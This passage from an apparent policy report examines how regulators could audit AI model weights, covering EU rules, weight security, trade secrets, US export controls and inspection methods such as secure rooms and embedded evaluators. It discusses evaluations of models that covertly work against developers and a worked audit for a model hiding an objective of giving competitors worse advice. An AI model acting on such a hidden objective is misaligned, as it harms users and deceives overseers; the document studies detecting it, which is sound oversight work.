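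The European Commission wants to keep its tests confidential, but its final text is narrower than the earlier version. It drops the words "and remove" and allows logging to be disabled only "to the extent necessary".

The change matters for security because an access log is part of RAND's SL1, so a system with no logs would fail even the lowest benchmark. Without logs, the developer might never notice that someone had stolen an evaluator's password. Monitoring proved useful in the March breach, when unusual network traffic and suspicious use of Amazon's interfaces alerted the Commission. A log without prompts and answers could still have raised both alerts, because neither requires anyone to read an evaluator's questions. A jointly agreed logging protocol, as BSA proposes, would be a good way to settle the details before an evaluation starts.

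If the Commission held its own copy, it would control the logs and the developer would not be able to see them. The implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to warn a developer about an intrusion, but it should, because the developer may be the first to recognise signs that a stolen model is in use.

### How well states keep secrets

Supporters of access reply that governments already guard secrets at least as dangerous as model weights. The US Department of Energy, which would run the testing programme under S. 2938, is responsible for nuclear weapons research. RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the United States requires for some of its most highly classified information, and government agencies have experience with that level of protection that most AI companies lack.

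This is a good reply for a body with classified facilities and cleared staff, although even such bodies have lost secrets. RAND's examples include serious breaches at American intelligence agencies. The reply is much weaker for the AI Office, a civilian regulator, and weaker still for a small firm the Office appoints to run tests.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to verify every outside expert's security before appointment, with no exceptions, and to require experts to delete what they hold when their contracts end. It also worried that one expert might evaluate several competing developers. A thief who broke into that expert's systems might find more than one company's weights. The final text still sets no minimum standard for an expert's security.

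RAND has described several ways to enforce security standards on AI developers, including a government regime for high-risk developers and an industry group that certifies companies. With a similar scheme for evaluators, the Commission could restrict work on weights to those who had passed an independent check.

### Access without custody, and open-weight models

Most of the objection is about who holds copies of the weights. An auditor who works on the developer's machines doesn't create another copy, and one who uses an API has no access to the weights. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, and no developer is known to have handed over secret weights for any of them.

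Giving evaluators access to the weights carries some risk even if they never hold a copy. Each evaluator's account is another way into the developer's systems, as the contractor's was in the Mythos incident. But a developer can close an account, limit how much data leaves through it, and watch for unusual traffic.

The objection does not apply to models whose weights are already public. RAND says securing particular copies of such a model no longer has any value. A regulator can keep Mistral Large 4 on any machine large enough to hold it, since a thief could download the same file from the internet.

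The one exception is a public model that an auditor fine-tunes to find out how dangerous it could become, because this creates new weights that nobody else has. A model trained to be as good as possible at designing biological weapons would need tight security from the moment it existed, and the auditor should delete it once the tests are over.

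## The commercial and cross-border objections

Developers would still object to sharing weights even if the regulator's copy could not be stolen. They argue that weights are trade secrets and that a European demand for them would encourage less scrupulous governments to demand them too. American developers also have to consider whether their own government would let them comply.

### Whether weights are trade secrets

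The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that meets three conditions. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The weights of a closed model should pass this test easily. Outsiders cannot get them, customers pay for access partly because they cannot run the model themselves, and developers guard the files. BSA's claim that the Directive protects weights is therefore right for closed models, but not for Mistral Large 4, whose weights stopped being secret when Mistral published them. Copyright protection is less certain, because copyright normally covers a person's creative choices and nobody chose the individual weights.

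A trade secret does not give its owner a right to refuse a regulator. The Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place any EU or national law that requires companies to disclose secrets to public authorities, and it treats legally required disclosure as lawful. A developer that objects therefore has to argue that the AI Act does not authorise the demand, or that the demand goes further than necessary.

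The second argument, from BSA, is that the AI Office can fully achieve its aims through the alternatives to weights that the Code of Practice lets developers offer outside evaluators: API access, on-site testing or secure hardware. This claim is too strong, because an evaluator cannot reliably tell from queries whether one model was derived from another. Secure hardware could be enough, but the evaluator would then be working on the weights.

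Trade-secret status matters more after the Commission has the weights. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect them, except in cases covered by Article 5 of the Directive, such as journalism and public-interest whistleblowing. A whistleblower could hardly use this exception to justify publishing a whole weight file, since a description of the problem would normally be enough. Article 78 also allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to adequate confidentiality rules. A developer could reasonably ask the Commission not to share weights this way.

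### What a competitor would learn

The commercial damage from a leak depends on what leaks. The file header of a closed model would show a rival the model's size and most of its design. If the rival also knew how many experts run for each token, it could estimate what the model costs to run. It would learn nothing about the training data or how the developer used that data.

The full file is worth far more. A rival could run the model, fine-tune it, or use its token probabilities to train a model of its own. It would also avoid the cost of training the original. Mistral reportedly trained a model for two months on 4,000 chips, which is about 5.8 million chip-hours, or $17 million at $3 per chip-hour, before salaries, data and failed experiments. A rival that sold a fine-tuned copy would risk exposure if anyone compared the weights, but a model trained on the stolen model's answers would be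 much harder to trace.

An auditor's report may reveal little about a model, as when it finds that one model does not derive from another. But a report that lists successful jailbreaks or describes an unusual training method would help both rivals and attackers. The Commission can redact a few lines of a report before publishing it, but redacting a weight file would make it useless for most tests.

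### Shared experts and the case file

CCIA Europe fears that one expert could examine several competing developers, which would pose a commercial risk as well as a security one. An expert can remember a clever design, though not a trillion weights, and might use that design when advising a rival. The European Commission's regulation requires officials to consider an expert's earlier appointments to evaluate models when they assess the expert's independence. The expert must also declare any interests and obey the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, which still applies after the work ends.

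The regulation does not forbid the same expert from examining rival companies' models, and a ban would be impractical because someone has to see both files to compare them. The regulation also sets no waiting period before an expert can take a job with a competitor. The 12-month period that Uuk proposed would be a reasonable addition.

The rules for a company's own outside advisers are stricter in this respect. Suppose the Commission accuses company A of copying company B's model. A's staff may see only redacted documents from the case file. Its outside advisers must be named in advance to see the full versions, and may use them only for that case and related ones. An adviser who joins A or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access. The Commission's own experts, who would probably work on the weights more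 closely, do not have to do this.

The Commission can require A's advisers to read documents on the Commission's premises. If it ever let them examine B's weights, this would be the only sensible way. Access to the file begins only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, so an evaluation that finds nothing wrong would not give A's advisers access to B's weights.

B would do better to settle the terms of the comparison before volunteering its weights as evidence. A company that supplies information voluntarily is treated as agreeing that the Commission may grant access to that information under these rules, which would weaken any later objection.

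A demand may also affect companies the Commission is not investigating. BSA points out that many models run on other companies' cloud servers, and a developer may have no right to let officials into those servers. It asked the Commission to access only infrastructure the developer owns or controls. The final text doesn't include that limit, so the Commission may have to negotiate with the cloud company separately.

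### How drug and financial regulators handle secrets

Drug regulators routinely hold secrets that companies keep from their competitors. A company that makes a drug ingredient can send details of its manufacturing process directly to the US Food and Drug Administration in a drug master file. A customer that uses the ingredient in a medicine can then refer to the file in its own application without seeing the confidential parts. The AI Office could similarly let A's experts check how it compared the models without giving them a copy of B's weights.

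The comparison has limits, because a company that stole weights would need only computers to use them, while one that stole a manufacturing process would still need a factory and regulatory approval.

Trading software is a closer match, and an American attempt to inspect it failed. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, proposed Regulation AT, which would have required many automated trading firms to keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. The firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets. As a compromise, the CFTC proposed in 2016 that its staff would need a subpoena or the commissioners' approval to see the code. It withdrew the whole proposal in 2020.

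The compromise was good, even though the rule still failed. Senior officials should have to approve any inspection of a company's most valuable secret, and this is a small burden if such inspections are rare. The European Commission already has a similar safeguard, since it must adopt a reasoned decision each time it demands access to a model.

### The precedent argument

The most hostile governments that BSA worries about probably don't need a European precedent. China's rules required "necessary" technical support three years before the EU regulation mentioned weights. A developer's best protection against such a government is to stay out of its market, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in China.

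The argument is stronger for governments that care about appearing lawful. One of them could copy the European list of access powers and leave out the reasoned decision, the duty of confidentiality and the right to go to court. If ten governments each kept a copy of the weights, and each had the 3% yearly chance of theft used as an example earlier, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be

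1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%.

This is a good reason for the Commission to make supervised access its normal practice. Governments that followed its example would then avoid creating ten more copies of the weights.

Other governments are also setting precedents. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU's published legal basis with the American executive order of June 2026. The order gives the US government a voluntary first look at models above a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which models qualify. Other governments will want access whatever the EU does, and a published law with a right of appeal is a better example for them to follow.

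### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids governments to make access to source code a condition of selling software. Regulators can still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The EU's agreement with Britain also bans demands that are not conditions of sale. Its exceptions include demands by courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting people's safety online.

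These clauses would do little to protect the developers most likely to face a European demand. The EU and the United States have no trade agreement with such a clause, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not rely on one. A British developer could ask its government to complain, and the Commission would then have to show that an exception covered its evaluation. Showing this should be easy if the Commission is investigating what a chatbot tells the public, but harder if it is investigating a model that only laboratories use.

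The clauses probably don't cover weights anyway. Source code normally means instructions that people write and can read, which weights are not. The EU regulation lists source code and weights separately. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes an American rule from 2025 that covered weights but not necessarily a model's architecture or other code. The North American agreement also protects an algorithm "expressed in" source code, but a model's source code does not contain its weights.

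This reading helps the Commission, but it also helps the governments that BSA fears. Negotiators who want to restrain those governments would have to name model weights in the clauses. That may take time, since the United States stopped supporting a source-code clause in world trade talks in October 2023 to leave itself more room to regulate.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate users by nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

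The government acted on reports that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the problem narrow. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that the public could not judge for itself because the order came in an unpublished letter.

Two weeks later, a second letter let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the wording. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that access began to return the next day.

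Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never treated API access to a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict foreigners everywhere, a use the firm calls unprecedented.

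### Whether sending weights to Brussels needs an American licence

Sending a weight file abroad looks much more like an ordinary export than answering questions through an API does. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the export rules cover the release of a file but apply awkwardly to a model that responds in real time. If the department can restrict API access, it can presumably restrict the weights too.

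In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement, no longer in force, for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists the countries for which the Commerce Department would presume approval, including Belgium, France and Germany. A developer could therefore have expected permission to send weights to the European Commission in Brussels. Luxembourg, where the Commission has data centres, was not on the list, so the department would have presumed refusal for exports there.

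The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed the control on weights from 19 November 2026. No general licence requirement specifically for weights is known to have replaced it.

The department could still send another company-specific letter, and supervised access might not avoid its restrictions. The June order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. European inspectors would have needed a licence to use the models even at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

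The November rule also suggests that the department is becoming more willing to control remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts the rule with the department's earlier advice that a company renting out computing power exports nothing to the user. However, the rule concerns chips and does not settle how remote access to models will be treated.

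Foreign public bodies have had mixed success in getting access to American models. ENISA eventually got access to Mythos 5, but AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar American organisations did. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials feared growing protectionism, but that Anthropic had not confirmed its reasons. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier.

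No court is known to have ruled on the June order. Anthropic chose to cooperate with the government. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but there may be little left for a court to decide now that the controls are gone.

EU law could also require a developer to hand over weights that American law forbids it to share, a conflict that is still untested. The developer could face a large fine in Europe or criminal penalties in the United States. The EU regulation partly addresses this by letting the Commission extend a deadline if the developer gives good reasons before it expires. The Commission should extend the deadline while the developer applies for an American licence, and should fine the developer only if it has not seriously tried to get one.

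### Whether weights are protected speech

An American developer might also resist a demand from its own government, such as one under S. 2938, by arguing that the First Amendment protects weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. He is concerned with licensing, in which the government decides who may release weights. A regulator that demands a confidential copy, however, does not stop the developer from publishing anything.

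The best-known precedent also concerns publication. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program online. A federal judge ruled that code was speech, and an appeals panel found the restrictions unconstitutional in 1999. But the court withdrew the panel's opinion for a rehearing that never finished, so the case produced no final appellate ruling, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*.

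Bernstein wanted to share his code, whereas a developer resisting an inspection wants to keep its weights secret. American agencies already subpoena company emails, which are plainly speech. Even if courts decided that weights were speech too, they would probably uphold a confidential demand for weights in a specific investigation. A law forcing developers to publish their weights would be much easier to challenge.

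## Inspecting weights without handing over a copy

Most objections to giving regulators weights are about giving them a copy. An auditor can also work on weights that stay under someone else's control. The table compares five ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Where the weights sit | What the auditor can do | What the developer can see | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended API | The developer's servers | Query and fine-tune the model, record activations and gradients | Every request, unless a regulator has the logging turned off | That the API reports honestly on the right model |
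| Secure room | An isolated machine on the developer's premises | Anything the machine's software allows | Who enters, what leaves, and perhaps the work itself | That the developer loaded the right files |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer's internal systems | Whatever the contract allows, often including talks with staff | Most of what the evaluators do | That the developer doesn't hold back important material |
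| Protected hardware | A sealed area of a computer, often at a cloud company | Run a test program fixed in advance | The result, but not the questions | The hardware's maker and the software in the sealed area |
| Cryptographic proof | The developer's machines | Check that an answer came from particular weights | The questions and answers | The mathematics, and that the public gets the same weights |

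### An extended API

An extended API returns activations, gradients and logits as well as the text an ordinary API returns, and it lets the auditor fine-tune the model on examples the auditor supplies. Some tests need access to only part of the model. Tlaie and Farrell note that sparse autoencoders need activations from only the layers under study, while tracing how parts of the model work together requires much deeper access.

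Extra outputs can reveal some of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could work out a model's size and architecture from its token probabilities. This is possible because each list of logits is the final scoring matrix multiplied by an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 128,256 entries but the activation has only 4,096 numbers, so every possible list is a combination of 4,096 basic ones. An auditor who collected 5,000 lists from a secret model and found that only 4,096 were linearly independent would know the model's width. That information might also be useful to a rival, though far less useful than the weights.

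The developer can limit the damage with accounts that expire automatically and give evaluators only the functions they need. Charnock and colleagues add that setting up these safeguards takes staff time, and that a company may have few people with the right experience.

The auditor also needs a way to check the developer's work. For fine-tuning, the auditor could add an invented fact to the training examples, such as the birthday of a person who doesn't exist. If the returned model gives that birthday when asked, the developer did train it. This doesn't prove that the developer started from the right model, so the auditor should first compare the API's answers with those of the public service.

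### A secure room

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". OpenAI tried a small version in 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined the company's system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers were accompanied on site and used company devices that "never left the premises".

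The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which the researchers could not then disclose independently. Inspection in the room worked, but those publication terms would be unacceptable for a public audit.

American courts have more experience with such rooms. In patent cases, one side's experts often inspect the other side's source code on a computer with no internet connection. Authors who sued OpenAI in the federal court in San Francisco agreed similar terms with the company for its training data in September 2024:

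- OpenAI would provide the data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet access.
- Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and sign a non-disclosure agreement.
- They could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room.
- They could take notes but not copy training data into them. OpenAI would supervise the transfer of electronic notes at the end of each day.

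These terms would suit static inspection of weights if they let the auditor bring in its own comparison software and the files of any open models it wanted to compare, and take out numerical results. The developer could check the size of those results.

In the New York Times' separate lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's side searched training data on machines that OpenAI ran. It had spent more than 150 hours on the search when, in November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased some of its work. The Times said it had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper had requested. When a developer runs the machines used for an inspection, the auditor should therefore keep backups of its work that the developer cannot alter.

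Unlike a private agreement, a court also provides a judge who can settle disputes about access. The Commission could do much the same by setting the terms of the room in its access decision, and the developer could take any objections to the EU's courts.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), their job would include checking safety commitments, reporting incidents and assessing how the company trains its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment.

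On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started working with a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

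Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share details if there is a strong enough reason and the request is approved internally. A weight file's header lists most of a model's design, so the METR team probably cannot read the file. Employee-like access is much broader than API access in other respects, but it may therefore be a poor way to find out a model's size or ancestry.

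METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can publicly object to the redactions. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs approval to publish. An intermediate tier will let evaluators publish freely but give them less access than METR has. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

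OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
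- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- **Goodfire** will study the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

OpenAI says assessors may get model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what they need. It does not say that they may copy any weights. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company.

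The assessors have narrower access than an ordinary employee. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with staff not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both views.

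Apollo cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an employee can normally talk to colleagues without getting approval first.

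Gyges makes a more basic objection to Anthropic's programme, that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. These ties don't make its findings wrong, and its right to publish without approval is a real protection. But a company that chooses its evaluators and can end their access has more control over them than a bank has over a government examiner.

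The developer must also trust the evaluators with its secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a small group. Even METR staff on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for public models, but it believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information.

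### Protected hardware

Protected hardware can keep both sides' secrets. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for a developer that won't share its weights and an auditor that won't share its questions. It relies on attestation and works in three steps:

1. The developer and the auditor check that a sealed area of a server is running the published software. The developer then sends its weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with its test program and questions. Only the sealed area can decrypt them.
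2. The sealed area runs the test and releases a single overall result.
3. It publishes the result in a public log, with a signed statement linking it to hashes of the model, the program and the questions.

The same system can later prove to a user that an answer came from the audited model. The team tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
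|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed area, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of cores, no protection, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, no protection, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of using the sealed area at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. The second figure seems to compare the graphics processor with the unprotected cores. By the prices in the table, the sealed area cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. A test of a million tokens would take over six days and cost $58 in the sealed area, while the graphics processor would finish in under an hour and a half for $1.20.

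Most of the slowdown comes from running the model on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected graphics processors to take perhaps five times as long as normal. It may be faster still, judging by the small slowdown that Cai and colleagues measured on a protected Nvidia chip.

Model size is a harder limit. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protection did not extend across several graphics processors, and Mistral Large 4 would need at least 27. Nvidia designed its later Blackwell chips to protect data passing between them, which should help, but the published prototype does not show that an audit of a leading model would work.

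The system also suits benchmarks better than searches for hidden behaviour. A benchmark has fixed questions and one score, but an investigator chooses each question in light of the last answer. The auditor could put an automated investigator inside the sealed area and release only its report. The developer would then have to check that no weights were hidden in the report. A 64-bit score can carry only eight bytes of them, but a long report full of numbers could carry many more.

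Both sides have to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. They could repeat the audit on systems from several makers, so that a false result would require every system to fail. But each extra system would also hold the secrets, and a flaw in any one could leak the weights.

### Cryptographic proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them, and they don't require trust in a hardware maker. However, the developer has to do the calculation itself, so it usually sees the auditor's questions.

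The proofs are still slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If proving time grew in proportion to active parameters, one run of Large 4 would take about an hour, and 500 prompts would take about three weeks. These estimates are rough because zkLLM was not built for mixture-of-experts models and newer systems may be faster. No public proof is known for a model of Large 4's size.

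For now, proofs make more sense for a calculation that the developer has to do only once. For example, the developer could in principle prove the result of a fixed comparison between its secret weights and Llama's without showing its weights to anyone. A proof cannot strengthen a weak test, though. If an auditor's questions fail to trigger a hidden behaviour, proving that the answers are genuine will not reveal it.

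### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice already calls for its signatories to let outsiders test their most capable models. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" access under the Code may mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match the last of these to white-box access.

For models already on the market, Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions, the versions with the fewest safeguards and the models' written reasoning. Signatories may provide this access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. They may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission, which partly addresses the worry that developers will train models to pass the tests.

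BSA cites this measure as evidence that the Code does not require signatories to give evaluators access to weights, which is correct if access means receiving a copy. But two of the listed options, on-site access and supplied hardware, can let an evaluator work on weights without a copy, and "appropriate" access may sometimes have to include activations or fine-tuning. The Code governs evaluations that developers arrange themselves and doesn't limit what the Commission may demand under Article 92 when it investigates a developer.

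The AI Office has said more about who should evaluate models. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations attended and were broadly positive but raised concerns. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office may still change its views.

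This standard could be awkward for embedded evaluators, who work in the developer's offices on the developer's machines. They may also find it harder to work for the Commission afterwards, since it has to consider an expert's recent contracts with AI providers.

### Searching a closed model for a hidden objective

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a closed model quietly gives worse advice to companies that compete with its developer, and wants to check without taking a copy of the weights. A reasonable audit would have four stages.

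An auditor can search the fine-tuning data for competitors' names and read a random sample of conversations. It can do this in a secure room or as an embedded evaluator, but an extended API would not normally give access to the data. The search exposes some of the developer's most valuable secrets to the auditor. The developer could withhold an incriminating file, so the auditor should compare the data with the training program's record of the files it loaded.

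The auditor gives the model thousands of ordinary business tasks, changing only the customer's name. An API is enough for this, as long as the auditor controls the full text the model receives. But the developer would learn from the names exactly what the auditor suspects. Protected hardware would hide the names. An API with question logging turned off would too, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to turn it off.

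**Compare the model with an earlier version.** The auditor could use the method of Minder and colleagues, which compares average activations. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, the raw activations from one layer would take up:

10,000 texts × 5 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 410 MB for each version.

If the software in the secure room did the averaging, the auditor would need to take away only 5 × 4,096 numbers, or about 41 KB. An extended API could also do the averaging. Either way, the auditor would get everything it needed for this test while the developer disclosed very little of its model.

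The developer could still ruin the comparison by supplying an earlier checkpoint that already favoured the developer. The auditor should therefore get a dated list of every saved checkpoint, with hashes recorded during training, and choose which one to use.

The auditor can **fine-tune the model** on a few examples of good advice to competitors, then test whether its other answers to competitors improve more than its answers to everyone else. A larger improvement for competitors would suggest, but not prove, that the model had been giving them worse advice than it could. An extended API or a secure room would allow this test. The prototype for protected hardware runs tests but does not fine-tune models, and a cryptographic proof of a full training run would be far too slow.

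Apollo's work at OpenAI is the closest real example of inspecting weights without receiving a copy. OpenAI will give Apollo unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and the computing power for its own tests. But the agreement refers to "selected" models and "relevant" data, which leaves room for OpenAI to influence what Apollo sees. Apollo will publish a list of questions it could not assess, which may be one of the most useful parts of its reports.

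For a regulator with legal powers, the secure room is the best choice for this audit. It allows all four stages, and the Commission could forbid the developer from recording the auditor's questions. Before starting, the auditor should check that the model in the room has the same hash as the one on the public servers. Otherwise the developer could limit what the audit finds by supplying a cleaner model.

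### The least intrusive access for each question

The table assumes that a regulator can set the terms of access and punish a developer that supplies false material.

| Question | Least intrusive access that answers it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the model? | The file header and configuration file | Check on site that the header belongs to the deployed file |
| Did its training cross a compute threshold? | Training logs, with no access to weights | Compare them with chip and electricity records |
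| Does it derive from a known model? | A comparison run in a secure room, which releases only the test results | The auditor supplies the software and the other model |
| Did the developer train it on a certain text? | A search of the training data on site, or token probabilities through an API if the data are gone | Test similar texts the model cannot have seen |
| What can it do as released? | An API with enough queries and control over the filters | Keep the questions out of the developer's logs |
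| What could it do after fine-tuning? | An API that allows fine-tuning | Plant an invented fact to check that training took place |
| Does it hide a behaviour? | No access can rule this out. Start with fine-tuning data and an API, then use activations and earlier versions in a secure room | The auditor chooses the checkpoints |
| Is it the model the public uses? | Hashes from attested public servers, or a comparison of answers with a trusted copy | Test through ordinary customer accounts |
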